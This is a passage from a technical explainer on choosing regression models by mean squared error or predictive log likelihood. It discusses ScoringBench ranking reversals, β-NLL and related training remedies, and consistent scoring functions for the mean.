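The ScoringBench benchmark from Landsgesell and colleagues gives a better idea of how common reversals are than examples built to produce them, since it covers 51 models and 101 datasets from fields such as finance, physics and engineering. The published results are a snapshot from September 2026. For each dataset, the benchmark splits the data into five parts and tests each model on every part in turn, with at most 2,400 training cases and 600 test cases each time. It then ranks the models within each dataset and averages the ranks over datasets, so a dataset with large errors counts no more than any other.

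The scoring rules that Landsgesell and colleagues describe do not include the log score. The nearest is the *density power divergence*. For a predictive density $f$ and an outcome $y$, the penalty is

$$\int f(t)^{1+\beta}\,dt - \Big(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\Big) f(y)^{\beta}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, this rule becomes the negative log likelihood plus a constant. ScoringBench uses several values of $\beta$, the smallest being 0.01. At that value the rule is close to the log score for ordinary outcomes but penalizes extreme ones much less. If a model predicts a standard normal distribution, the penalty for an outcome ten standard deviations from the mean, relative to one at the mean, is 50 nats under the log score and 39 under this rule. At thirty standard deviations the penalties are 450 and 99. The penalty under this rule levels off at about 100, while the log score has no upper limit.

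The paper prints full tables for RMSE, the CRPS and a score for 90% intervals, so the CRPS is the best available substitute for log likelihood. However, it is more closely related to squared error than log likelihood is. The two belong to a family of scores in which an exponent controls the weight on large errors. An exponent of 1 gives the CRPS, and the score approaches squared error as the exponent approaches 2. RMSE therefore probably agrees with the CRPS more often than it would with log likelihood.

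The table gives each model's place out of 51, with its mean rank in brackets.

| Model | Place on CRPS | Place on RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| ExaOneTabular | 1 (8.7) | 1 (8.6) |
| TabPFN 3 | 2 (8.7) | 2 (9.9) |
| TabICLv2 | 12 (14.1) | 13 (15.9) |
| TabPFN 2.5, fine-tuned on squared error | 14 (14.8) | 5 (14.1) |
| TabPFN 2.5 | 24 (18.2) | 25 (19.3) |
| TabPFN 2.6 | 28 (22.9) | 22 (18.1) |
| TabICLv2 with a conformal wrapper | 31 (32.0) | 30 (23.2) |
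| FlexCode with a random forest | 37 (39.6) | 44 (42.4) |
| Forest diffusion | 41 (41.4) | 34 (35.5) |

The same two models lead both tables, but some models further down change order. For example, someone choosing between TabPFN 2.5 and 2.6 would pick 2.5 based on CRPS and 2.6 based on RMSE.

Of the 51 entries, 21 are fine-tuned variants of two models and are very similar to one another. The other 30 form 435 pairs, and 35 of those pairs, or 8%, are in opposite orders in the two tables. All 35 reversals could be due to chance. Landsgesell and colleagues use the Nemenyi test. With this many models and datasets, two mean ranks must differ by about 8.4 places to be significantly different under that test, and none of the 35 pairs differs by that much in either table.

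The choice of measure still matters, because one measure may reveal a fault that the other barely shows. TabICLv2 is a pretrained model that predicts a full distribution. Landsgesell and colleagues also tested it with a conformal wrapper, which replaces that distribution with one built from the model's errors on other data. The wrapper worsens the mean rank by 17.8 places on the CRPS, far beyond the threshold for significance, but by only 7.3 places on RMSE, which falls short of it.

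Landsgesell and colleagues also report that many of the effect sizes are negligible, particularly between fine-tuned variants. That label can be misleading for comparisons between different kinds of model. One XGBoost model has a mean rank of 39.0 on RMSE, against 8.6 for the leader, yet the difference still counts as negligible in the benchmark. The effect size is calculated from raw scores pooled over all the datasets, and because the targets have different units, the scores differ far more between datasets than between models. The mean ranks do not have this problem, and they changed little when Landsgesell and colleagues varied the maximum number of cases per dataset from 1,000 to 8,000.

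Squared error and the log score can disagree much more when models predict events instead of quantities. The squared error of a predicted probability is called the Brier score. Landsgesell and colleagues cite a study by Merkle and Steyvers (2013) in which the rankings from the Brier score and the log score had a correlation of only 0.15.

### Counts for log likelihood itself

*Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* reports RMSE and NLL for the same models on 11 tasks. Eight use small datasets from the UCI repository, a standard source of test problems. Two are simulations of physical equations, and the last is a forecast of surface temperatures in Europe.

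A diffusion model generates an outcome by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Repeating this gives a sample from the predictive distribution. The baseline in these experiments estimates only the average noise to remove at each step, while the newer variants estimate a distribution for the noise. One variant uses a Gaussian for each output, another uses a mixture of Gaussians, and a third draws samples. The experiments outside the UCI datasets also include a multivariate variant, which models correlations between outputs. The NLL is the Gaussian approximation described earlier.

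The model with the lowest RMSE differs from the one with the lowest NLL on seven of the 11 tasks, counting ties as agreement. Comparing the models two at a time gives 74 pairs.

| Pairs | Same order | Opposite order | Tied on either measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI, baseline against a newer variant | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| UCI, two newer variants | 5 | 13 | 6 |
| Simulations and temperature | 13 | 9 | 4 |
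| All | 34 | 25 | 15 |

Excluding ties, the measures rank the two models differently in 25 of 59 pairs, or 42%. On the UCI datasets, the rankings seldom differ when one of the models is the baseline, which usually does worse on both measures. But they differ in 13 of the 18 pairs that compare two newer variants.

Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because the RMSEs are often nearly equal. On the concrete strength dataset, the newer variants have RMSEs of 4.72, 4.73 and 4.81, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 across splits of the data. Their NLLs of 9.63, 7.93 and 4.97 put the three models in the opposite order, but vary even more from split to split. All the models use the same splits, so the differences between them may be more reliable than the standard deviations suggest.

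The reversals also have a systematic cause: most of the models predict too little spread. On the concrete data, the 95% intervals of the three newer variants contain only 68%, 68% and 73% of the outcomes. The variant that draws samples, at 73%, has the best NLL there. It has the best NLL on five of the eight UCI datasets, and on all five its intervals cover at least as many outcomes as any other model's. On these datasets, the least overconfident model has the best NLL, even where its means are slightly worse.

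The constant-spread formula shows how much the overconfidence worsens the NLL. On the concrete data, the sampling variant's RMSE of 4.81 would give an NLL of 2.99 with the best constant spread, whereas its own predicted spreads give 4.97. On seven of the eight UCI datasets, every model's NLL would improve if one well-chosen constant replaced its predicted spreads, and the reversals would disappear. The exception is the naval propulsion dataset, where the newer variants' own spreads give an NLL 0.35 to 0.4 nats lower than the best constant does.

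On the wine quality data, the four models have almost identical RMSEs of 0.66 or 0.67, but their average NLLs range from 116 to 3,903. Wine quality is a whole-number rating, and a model whose samples nearly all fall on one rating has a tiny predictive variance. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.01 and the actual rating is one point away from the prediction, that wine adds about 5,000 nats to the total. A few such wines can decide the ranking on NLL but have little effect on RMSE.

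### When the predicted spread is useful

A poorly chosen spread does not explain every reversal. In one simulation, based on Burgers' equation (a simple model of fluid flow), the multivariate variant has the lowest RMSE, 0.00070, compared with 0.00081 for the variant with separate Gaussians. But it has the worst NLL of the five models, −6.10, while the separate-Gaussian variant has the best, −7.12.

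The lower RMSE is weak evidence for the multivariate variant, since RMSE varied from run to run by more than the difference between the two models. The gap in NLL is about ten times the variation between runs. According to the constant-spread formula, the separate-Gaussian variant gains roughly 1.4 nats over the best constant spread, and the multivariate variant only about a quarter of a nat. Giving both models a constant spread would therefore reverse the NLL ranking by discarding information about where the errors are likely to be large. It would be better to multiply each model's spreads by a single factor, which corrects their overall size but preserves how they vary between inputs.

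The paper tests a similar adjustment by shrinking the variance that the diffusion models use at each step. RMSE was usually best with no shrinkage. For the newer variants that predict a Gaussian or a mixture, CRPS was best when the variance was cut to around a twentieth, and it improved by up to a factor of two. So the best settings for a single trained model can also depend on the measure. Unlike an ordinary variance refit, this adjustment makes the mean somewhat less accurate when it improves the distribution, because it changes how the model generates its samples.

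### When the measures agree

In the Monte Carlo dropout results that Sluijterman and colleagues criticised, the two measures selected different methods on at most one of the ten datasets. This agreement was not independent evidence that dropout estimated uncertainty well, because a more accurate predicted mean improves both measures.

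## Why do models trained on log likelihood often predict the mean worse?

A neural network that predicts a mean and a variance usually learns by minimising NLL. In many experiments, its means are less accurate than those of the same network trained on squared error. The true mean gives the best expected value under both losses, so the lower accuracy comes mostly from the training process, in which the predicted variance controls how strongly the network corrects each error in its mean.

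### How a poor fit gets stuck

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Write $v = s^2$ for the predicted variance. For one training case, the Gaussian NLL is $\tfrac12\log v + (y-m)^2/(2v)$ plus a constant, and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{NLL}}{\partial m} = \frac{m-y}{v}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{NLL}}{\partial v} = \frac{1}{2v} - \frac{(y-m)^2}{2v^2} = \frac{v-(y-m)^2}{2v^2}.$$

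The gradient for the mean is the error divided by the predicted variance $v$. The gradient for $v$ is negative when the squared error exceeds $v$, so training raises $v$ until it matches the typical squared error at similar inputs.

Early in training, a network usually fits some regions of the input better than others. Where it fits badly, the predicted variance grows to match the large errors, which shrinks the gradient that would correct the mean. Where it fits well, the variance falls and the gradient grows. If the network misses by 0.01 in one region and by 0.3 in another, and its predicted variances match the squared errors, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean is 30 times larger in the first region.

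| | Well-fitted region | Badly fitted region |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the mean | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Predicted variance | 0.0001 | 0.09 |
| Gradient of half the squared error | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Gradient of the NLL | 100 | 3.3 |

The gradient from squared error is 30 times larger in the badly fitted region than in the well-fitted one, and NLL reverses this ratio. Both regions share the network's parameters, so under NLL the region that needs less correction dominates the updates. A higher learning rate speeds up learning in both regions, but the large gradients in the well-fitted region limit how high it can be set.

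Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) made this diagnosis in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. (*Heteroscedastic* means that the size of the noise varies with the input.) They trained a network on the curve $0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ with noise of standard deviation 0.01. With squared error as the loss, the network reached the best possible mean in about 100,000 updates. With NLL, it still fitted only part of the wave after ten million updates. Changing the optimiser, settings or architecture did not help.

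The NLL-trained network first learned roughly the best straight line and treated the rest of the wave as noise. Errors above and below the line cancelled, so the mean was slow to move away from it. Once the network began to fit one part of the wave, the other parts had less influence on training. Seitzer and colleagues describe this weighting as a change in how often training samples each point. For points in the badly fitted region, the effective probability of being sampled fell from 0.001 to about 0.00001. The squared exponential model in Deshpande and colleagues' example also treated a wave as noise, so it probably failed in a similar way.

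### Reducing the influence of the variance

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose, called β-NLL, multiplies each case's loss by its predicted variance to the power β:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \lfloor v^{\beta} \rfloor\left(\tfrac12\log v + \frac{(y-m)^2}{2v}\right).$$

The brackets mean that training treats the factor as a constant when it calculates gradients. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by changing the factor itself. The gradient for the mean becomes

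$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_\beta}{\partial m} = \frac{m-y}{v^{1-\beta}}.$$

With β = 0, this is the ordinary NLL gradient. With β = 1, the variance cancels and leaves $m-y$, the gradient of half the squared error. The recommended starting value, β = 0.5, weights each error by $1/s$ instead of $1/s^2$.

Seitzer and colleagues compared the losses on 12 UCI datasets and on two tasks in which a model predicts how an object will move. ObjectSlide is a one-dimensional simulation, and Fetch-PickAndPlace simulates a robot arm. The table gives some of the results, with the training loss at the head of each column.

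| Dataset | RMSE, NLL | RMSE, β = 0.5 | RMSE, squared error | Log likelihood, NLL | Log likelihood, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 6.08 | 5.61 | 4.96 | −3.25 | −3.29 |
| Energy | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 | −3.22 | −2.41 |
| Yacht | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 | −2.86 | −2.47 |
| ObjectSlide | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 | 7.97 | 9.28 |
| Fetch-PickAndPlace | 0.00163 | 0.00096 | 0.00103 | 18.72 | 24.68 |

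On the last two tasks, training on NLL gave a worse log likelihood as well as a worse RMSE, so the inaccurate mean did not come with a better distribution. β-NLL did not always improve the mean. On the yacht data, its average RMSE was nearly twice that of ordinary NLL, though it varied a lot between splits. Training on squared error gave the best RMSE, or statistically tied with the best, on all 12 UCI datasets. β-NLL with β = 0.5 did so on seven and ordinary NLL on five.

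When a network is too small to fit every region well, the choice of loss also affects which cases it fits well. On ObjectSlide, the NLL-trained model assigned high variance to a group of difficult cases and largely ignored them. These were the most important cases, in which objects interacted. Ignoring them would have been reasonable if their outcomes had been truly noisy, but a high predicted variance doesn't distinguish noise from a poor fit.

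The value of the β-NLL loss does not indicate a model's quality. For example, with β = 1, two models with well-fitted constant spreads and MSEs of 0.001 and 0.01 have average losses of −0.0030 and −0.0180, so the worse model has the lower loss. Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring training with the original NLL, and also with RMSE if the mean matters.

### A baseline that predicts only the mean

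Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, proposed testing for this problem by comparing the full model with a mean-only baseline. The baseline is the same network without the parts that serve only the variance, trained on squared error. The full model is *faithful* if its MSE is no worse than the baseline's. Both networks are equally capable of representing the mean, so a worse MSE suggests that the training is the cause.

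Their own method is guaranteed to pass the test because it changes two gradients. It multiplies the mean's gradient by the predicted variance, which gives the squared-error gradient, as setting β = 1 also does. It also stops the variance's gradient from changing any layers that the mean and variance share, which setting β = 1 does not do. With the same starting parameters and random seed, the mean then receives exactly the same updates as in the baseline.

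Stirn and colleagues tested this on 11 UCI datasets, with targets scaled to unit variance. On the naval propulsion data, the mean-only baseline and their method both had an RMSE of 0.0247, compared with 0.533 for ordinary NLL training, 0.159 for β = 0.5 and 0.0262 for β = 1. Ordinary NLL training had the best or joint-best RMSE on only one of the 11 datasets.

However, an accurate mean did not ensure a good distribution. The method had a higher log likelihood than ordinary NLL training on seven datasets and a lower one on four. On the Boston housing data, it scored −17.4 nats, compared with −2.04 for ordinary training. With the same means and the best constant spread, it would have scored about −0.23. The guarantee also has a drawback, since the method can never predict the mean better than the baseline. β-NLL sometimes does. On one set of gene-silencing measurements, its RMSE was 0.272,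 compared with 0.279 for the baseline.

Both remedies are now common. *Patch2Loc* (2025), a method for finding brain lesions, trains with β = 0.5, and *CAAL* (2026), on atmospheric data, includes both among its standard comparisons. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same gradients for datasets where some target values are rare, and calls the suppressed correction of the mean "optimization laziness".

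Both remedies still leave models overconfident, because they estimate the spread from errors on the same data used to train the mean. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested β-NLL with β = 1 and a loss adapted from that of Stirn and colleagues on networks that infer unknown parameters from data. Both losses left the MSE nearly unchanged and the predicted distributions too narrow. β-NLL gained about 0.9 nats. The paper's own method, which estimates the spread from errors on cases held out from fitting the mean, gained more than ten times as much.

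### Choosing when to stop training

Models trained on NLL may predict the mean worse partly because their training stops too early. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained networks on molecules, photographs of faces and tabular data, and stopped every run according to the accuracy of the mean on held-out data. They found no general loss of accuracy from NLL training. On California house prices, the network trained on NLL had a mean absolute error of 0.291, against 0.308 for a network with a constant spread. On one molecular energy, NLL training did slightly worse, at 5.89 against 5.64. They suspect that earlier studies stopped training based on validation NLL, before the mean had finished improving.

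An invented training run shows how this can happen. The predicted variance is a constant that always equals the training MSE.

| Passes through the data | Training MSE | Validation MSE | Validation NLL | Validation NLL after a variance refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.52 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.57 | 1.42 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.36 | 1.37 |

Validation NLL is best after 10 passes, when validation MSE is a third higher than after 40. The predicted mean keeps improving after the tenth pass, but the predicted spread shrinks with the training errors, which fall faster than the validation errors. After a variance refit, the model from 40 passes also has the better NLL.

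Anyone who plans to refit the spread should therefore choose when to stop training by validation MSE, or by NLL calculated after the refit. Jordahn and colleagues refit a spread that varies with the input by multiplying all the predicted variances by a single factor estimated on held-out data. Without this step, their NLL-trained networks had extremely poor log likelihoods. If nobody will adjust the spread before the model is used, unadjusted NLL is the right measure of the quality of its predicted distributions, though it may select a model with a less accurate mean.

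Early stopping cannot explain every failure, since the sine network still did not fit the curve after ten million updates. Jordahn and colleagues also report mean absolute error, which gives less weight than MSE to the few very large errors one would expect if a network ignored its hardest cases.

Their own solution trains the mean on squared error first and then fits the spread on held-out data without changing the mean. To fit the spread, it uses information from several layers of the network, because layers trained only to predict the mean may discard what is needed to predict the noise. On the same molecular energy, its NLL was −3.46, compared with −2.93 for ordinary NLL training and −2.32 for the method of Stirn and colleagues. It was the best or close to the best on most datasets.

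### When learning the spread improves the mean

Giving noisy cases less weight can make the mean more accurate. If half of 100 measurements of the same quantity have a noise standard deviation of 1 and the other half have 10, their plain average has a standard error of 0.71, while an average that weights each measurement by $1/\sigma^2$ has a standard error of 0.14. NLL training applies similar weights, so it can improve the predicted mean if the predicted variances reflect real noise.

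Electricity prices may be such a case. In *Halo*, Cataldo (2026) added a predicted spread to three forecasting networks and tested them on five markets. MSE and mean absolute error fell in 28 of 30 comparisons. Average MSE fell most, by 16.5%, for a network whose original version minimised absolute error, so that result is not a fair comparison with squared-error training. For the two networks originally trained on squared error, average MSE fell by 2.6% and 3.7%. Both used β-NLL with β = 0.5, so their results support partial weighting by the variance more than they support ordinary NLL.

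*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found that ordinary NLL training also beat squared error on a physics problem, even without noise in the data. Weighting by noise cannot explain that result, so the effect of a training loss on the mean is hard to predict.

### Training on a score does not guarantee the best result on it

The same uncertainty applies to other losses. Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned RealTabPFN v2.5, a version of TabPFN, on different scoring rules and evaluated each variant on the ScoringBench datasets. Their abstract also mentions TabICL, but they report fine-tuning results only for RealTabPFN. The training losses included squared error, energy scores, including the CRPS, and the continuous ranked logarithmic score (CRLS), which compares cumulative distributions as the CRPS does but with a logarithmic penalty.

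Fine-tuning on squared error reduced RMSE by only about 1% on average. Of the variants trained on energy scores, the one with an exponent of 0.5 was among the best at every exponent used for evaluation, including those close to squared error. Variants trained with larger exponents were often not the best even at the exponent they were trained with.

The CRPS results in ScoringBench show the same mismatch. The variant trained on CRLS had the best mean rank of all the fine-tuned models, 11.1, ahead of the variant trained on the CRPS itself. The original model's mean rank was 18.2, and a variant trained on cross-entropy, which is equivalent to the log score for a model that predicts a histogram, did no better at 18.4. Even the difference between the CRLS variant and the original model is not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for CRLS as a training loss. But the results do show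 that training on the evaluation score does not guarantee the best performance on that score.

Landsgesell and colleagues suggest that the loss interacts with training length, the model's capacity and its other settings, though their experiments do not separate these causes. They recommend treating the training score as another setting to tune, and choosing the evaluation score to suit the decision the predictions will inform.

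For someone who needs accurate means, this implies training networks on squared error, NLL and β-NLL and comparing their validation MSEs. Someone who needs predictive distributions can compare the same networks by validation log likelihood, after fitting a spread to the held-out errors of the one trained on squared error. Cataldo points out that this second comparison must include the constants in the NLL. Gaussian and Laplace densities have different constants, so leaving them out could change which model scores best.

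## When should mean squared error choose the model?

Mean squared error is the right measure for choosing a model when the user needs only the mean of the predictive distribution. It is often unclear whether the mean is all they need, because people tend to ask for "a prediction" without saying which number they want.

### A request for a prediction has to name a target

*On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who sees a 35% chance of no rain and a skewed distribution of amounts if it rains. The mean of the whole distribution is 2.9 mm, the median is 2.5 mm and the 90th percentile is 7.0 mm. All three describe the distribution correctly, so a forecaster asked for a single number still has to choose which one to issue.

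*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) argues that a request for a point forecast is incomplete unless it specifies either a feature of the distribution, such as the mean, or the scoring function the evaluator will use. A forecaster who knows the scoring function can work out which number has the best expected score. If the request specifies a feature instead, the evaluator has to pick a scoring function that gives that feature the best expected score.

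Let $S(x,y)$ be the penalty for predicting $x$ when the outcome is $y$, and let $T(F)$ be the requested feature of the distribution $F$. The scoring function is *consistent* for $T$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim F}\,[S(T(F),Y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim F}\,[S(x,Y)] \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } F.$$

A scoring function is strictly consistent for a feature if no other prediction scores as well on average as that feature. A feature is *elicitable* if some scoring function is strictly consistent for it. The mean and the quantiles are elicitable under mild conditions. Conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk, is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Gneiting proves that it is not elicitable, so no average score can reliably rank forecasts of it.

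### Squared error targets the mean and absolute error the median

Expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared gap between the prediction and the true mean, so predicting the true mean minimizes it.

For absolute error, let $M$ be a median and compare it with a higher prediction $x$. Moving from $M$ up to $x$ adds exactly $x-M$ to the error for every outcome at or below $M$, and saves at most $x-M$ for every outcome above it. Therefore

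$$\mathbb{E}|Y-x| - \mathbb{E}|Y-M| \;\ge\; (x-M)\,\big[P(Y\le M) - P(Y>M)\big] \;\ge\; 0,$$

because at least half the probability lies at or below the median. The same argument in reverse covers predictions below $M$.

The mean and median of a skewed distribution can be far apart, so using the wrong measure can reverse a ranking. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. Each day's price was the square of a normal variable with mean zero, whose variance changed from day to day. A "statistician" knew each day's variance, which equals the mean of that day's price, and predicted it. An "optimist" always predicted 5 and a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05, although the long-run average price is 1.

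| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error ÷ outcome | Absolute error ÷ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best prediction for each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician predicts the correct mean every day but comes first only on squared error. The median price is 0.455 times the mean, so absolute error favours low predictions, and the pessimist narrowly wins. Dividing the error by the outcome makes it very large on days when the price is near zero, which favours predictions near zero. Dividing it by the prediction favours high predictions. The last row shows a forecaster who knew the measure in advance and issued the best number for it, which is the median under absolute error.

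The optimist and pessimist are caricatures, but the same reversal can happen between two well-informed forecasters. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated products whose lifetimes are the sum of three random durations. Two forecasters know the first two durations and have to predict the third, which averages one month. One uses the correct distribution and the other assumes an average of half a month. When both forecast the mean, the correct forecaster has the lower squared error, 0.987 against 1.229, but the higher absolute error, 0.729 against 0.706, because the third duration has a median of 0.69 months, which is closer to a half than to one. When both forecast the median instead, the correct forecaster has the lower absolute error, 0.686 against 0.754.

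### Uses that call for the mean

The mean is the right prediction when the loss from an error grows with its square. Suppose an electricity supplier has to buy or sell electricity to cover any gap between predicted and actual demand, and the cost per unit rises in proportion to the gap. The total cost is then proportional to the gap squared. More generally, if a loss depends only on the size and direction of the error, is lowest at zero and curves smoothly upwards on both sides, it is approximately quadratic for small errors. The approximation fails if the loss has a sharp corner at zero, as it does when each unit of shortage costs more than each unit of surplus. The best prediction is then usually a quantile.

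The mean is also the right prediction for anyone who will add many predictions together. The expected value of a total is the sum of the expected values, even when the outcomes depend on one another, which is not generally true of medians. Taggart and Loveday recommend considering the mean for rainfall partly for this reason, since users add up forecasts over successive hours or across a river catchment.

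Suppose a landlord has to budget for 100 repairs. Each has a 70% chance of costing $1,000, a 20% chance of costing $3,000 and a 10% chance of costing $15,000. The median cost of a repair is $1,000 and the mean is $2,800.

| Prediction for each repair | Mean absolute error | RMSE | Budget for 100 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, $1,000 | $1,800 | $4,520 | $100,000 |
| Mean, $2,800 | $2,520 | $4,140 | $280,000 |

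The expected bill is $280,000. A landlord who chose between the two predictions by absolute error would pick the one that gives a budget of $100,000, which is enough only if all 100 repairs are cheap. If the repairs are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $41,000. If the costs tend to rise together, the actual bill can differ more from $280,000, but its expected value is the same.

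The mean is also no longer the best prediction if the evaluator squares percentage errors, which divide each error by the outcome. Gneiting shows that weighting squared error by a function $w$ of the outcome changes the best prediction from $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ to $\mathbb{E}[Y\,w(Y)]/\mathbb{E}[w(Y)]$. For squared percentage error, $w(y)=1/y^2$, and the best prediction for a repair falls from $2,800 to about $1,070.

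Models of the logarithm of cost can cause a similar underestimate. If a model predicts a Gaussian with mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$ for the log cost, the median cost is $e^a$ and the mean cost is $e^{a+s^2/2}$, which is 65% higher than the median when $s=1$. The predicted mean in dollars depends on the predicted spread of the log cost, so an error in the spread worsens the MSE here.

Even when the mean is the right target, the model with the lower MSE on individual predictions may not give the better totals. Suppose one model's mean is $1 too low for every case, while another's is $3 too high or $3 too low at random. The first model's error adds 1 to its MSE and the second's adds 9. But over 100 cases, the first model's total is off by $100 and the second's typically by only $30, because its errors partly cancel. If only totals will be used, it is better to group the held-out cases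 as they will be grouped in practice and calculate the squared error of the group totals.

### Other scoring functions for the mean

Squared error is not the only scoring function that is consistent for the mean. Gneiting reviews a theorem by Savage (1971) which shows that, under mild conditions, the consistent functions are exactly the *Bregman functions*,

$$S(x,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y-x),$$

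where $\phi$ is a convex function. The choice $\phi(t)=t^2$ gives squared error. To see why they are all consistent, subtract the expected score of the true mean $\mu$ from that of $x$. The result is $\phi(\mu)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(\mu-x)$, which is never negative because a convex function lies on or above its tangent lines.

Another Bregman function, called QLIKE, applies to positive outcomes:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{y}{x} - \log\frac{y}{x} - 1.$$

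QLIKE corresponds to the negative log likelihood of an exponential distribution with mean $x$, which is $\log x + y/x$, just as squared error corresponds to the negative log likelihood of a Gaussian with a fixed spread.

Squared error and QLIKE can rank models differently. Suppose the true mean is 1 at one input and 100 at another. Model A predicts 2 and 100, while model B predicts 1 and 110. Averaged over the two inputs, the errors in the mean add 0.5 to A's expected squared error and 50 to B's, but 0.097 to A's expected QLIKE and 0.002 to B's. QLIKE depends on the ratio of outcome to prediction, so it penalises A more for doubling the small value than B for overpredicting the large one by 10%.

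*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2020) shows when such disagreements can arise. All Bregman functions rank two forecasts the same way in expectation if both models are correctly specified, neither has estimation error, and one forecaster has all the information that the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the function. In one of Patton's simulations, one forecaster repeated the latest value of a series, while another used the correct formula but estimated its coefficients from 100 observations. The first had the lower squared error, but the second did better under Bregman functions that give much more weight to extreme values.

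Patton found a similar reversal in forecasts of US inflation over 136 quarters. A survey of professional forecasters had a slightly lower squared error than a survey of consumers, but consumers did better under some functions that emphasise high inflation. For one such function, the order changed when errors around 6% inflation had about seven times the weight of errors around 2%. None of the differences between the surveys was statistically significant under any of these functions.

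Patton concludes that evaluators should announce one specific loss function rather than only naming the mean as the target. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) adds that they should choose the function before looking at the data, so that they cannot pick one that favours a particular forecast. It also recommends that the function reflect the actual consequences of errors for the user, if these are known.

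A result in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) helps with that choice. Suppose an investor can pay $\theta$ now to receive an unknown amount $y$ later, and invests whenever the predicted mean is above $\theta$. If $\theta$ lies between the prediction and the outcome, the decision is wrong and costs the investor $|y-\theta|$ compared with perfect foresight. Ehm and colleagues prove that every Bregman function is a weighted combination of these costs over values of $\theta$. Squared error gives every $\theta$ the same weight, while QLIKE weights each by $1/\theta^2$ and so emphasises small values.

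They also suggest plotting each model's average cost against $\theta$, in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one model's curve is never above the other's, that model does at least as well under every Bregman function, so there is no need to choose a particular function. If the curves cross, the better model can depend on the function chosen. Squared error is then the natural choice when an error of a given size matters equally everywhere, as in a budget, where a $100 error matters as much for a cheap repair as for an expensive one.

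### When a few cases dominate the average

The outcomes that make the mean differ from the median can also make MSE unreliable on a small test set. In the repair example, the 10% of repairs that cost $15,000 account for 87% of the MSE for the correct prediction of $2,800. With only 20 repairs in the test set, the $1,000 prediction has about a 13% chance of having the lower MSE, mainly because there is a 12% chance that the set contains no $15,000 repair.

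Removing the expensive repairs as outliers would make the comparison more stable, but the remaining repairs average about $1,440, and a budget based on that figure would cover only about half the expected bill. Switching to absolute error would change the target from the mean to the median. More test data would make the comparison more stable while keeping the mean of all repairs as the target.

A different Bregman function can also reduce the influence of extreme cases without changing the target. For rainfall, Taggart and Loveday suggest

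$$S(x,y) = G(x) - G(y) + G'(x)(y-x),$$

where $G$ is a smooth cumulative distribution fitted to past rainfall, with a density that falls as the amount rises. Large errors then count for less than under squared error. In volatility forecasting, Gneiting cites a recommendation by Patton and Sheppard (2009) to use QLIKE because statistical tests based on it are better at detecting differences between forecasts. The drawback is that such functions give less weight to accuracy at high values. If the expensive repairs are what could ruin the budget, this is a poor trade, and it is better to collect more data and keep squared error.

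### Is it wrong to judge a probabilistic model by its mean?

MSE is a suitable measure for choosing a model when the user takes only the mean from each prediction. Two models with the same means then lead to the same actions and the same results, however different their distributions are. Errors in the spread or shape matter to that user only if they also affect the mean. Choosing by log likelihood could do harm, since it may select a model with a less accurate mean because its spread is better. The mean may even fall between two peaks, at a value that almost never occurs, and still be the right number to put into a total. Some statisticians object to choosing a probabilistic model by MSE at all. King (2023), in *Choosing the right forecast*, writes that MSE is no longer appropriate when the forecast is a whole distribution and that proper scoring rules should replace it, which is good advice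 for people who use the distribution.

A user probably needs only the mean if they would act the same way when the model predicted the same mean with twice the spread. A landlord who sets aside exactly the expected bill would still set aside the same amount. But a landlord who adds a reserve to keep the risk of overspending below 5% would need a larger one, and MSE does not measure whether the predicted spread is accurate enough to set it.

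Choosing a model by MSE also gives no reason to trust its intervals. Model A in the earlier comparison had exactly the right mean but half the right spread, so its 95% intervals would contain only 67% of outcomes. Anyone who later wants intervals from a model chosen by MSE will first need to evaluate its predictive distributions on held-out data, and will probably need to refit its variance.

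## When should predictive log likelihood choose the model?

Modellers should use predictive log likelihood to choose the model when people will use the predicted probabilities themselves, particularly if nobody knows in advance which probabilities they will need. For example, if a weather service publishes a distribution for tomorrow's wind speed, a crane operator and an electricity trader will look at different parts of it. The difference between two models' log likelihoods estimates how much closer one is to the true distribution in KL divergence, and it has a practical meaning in betting and data compression.

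### Bets and code lengths

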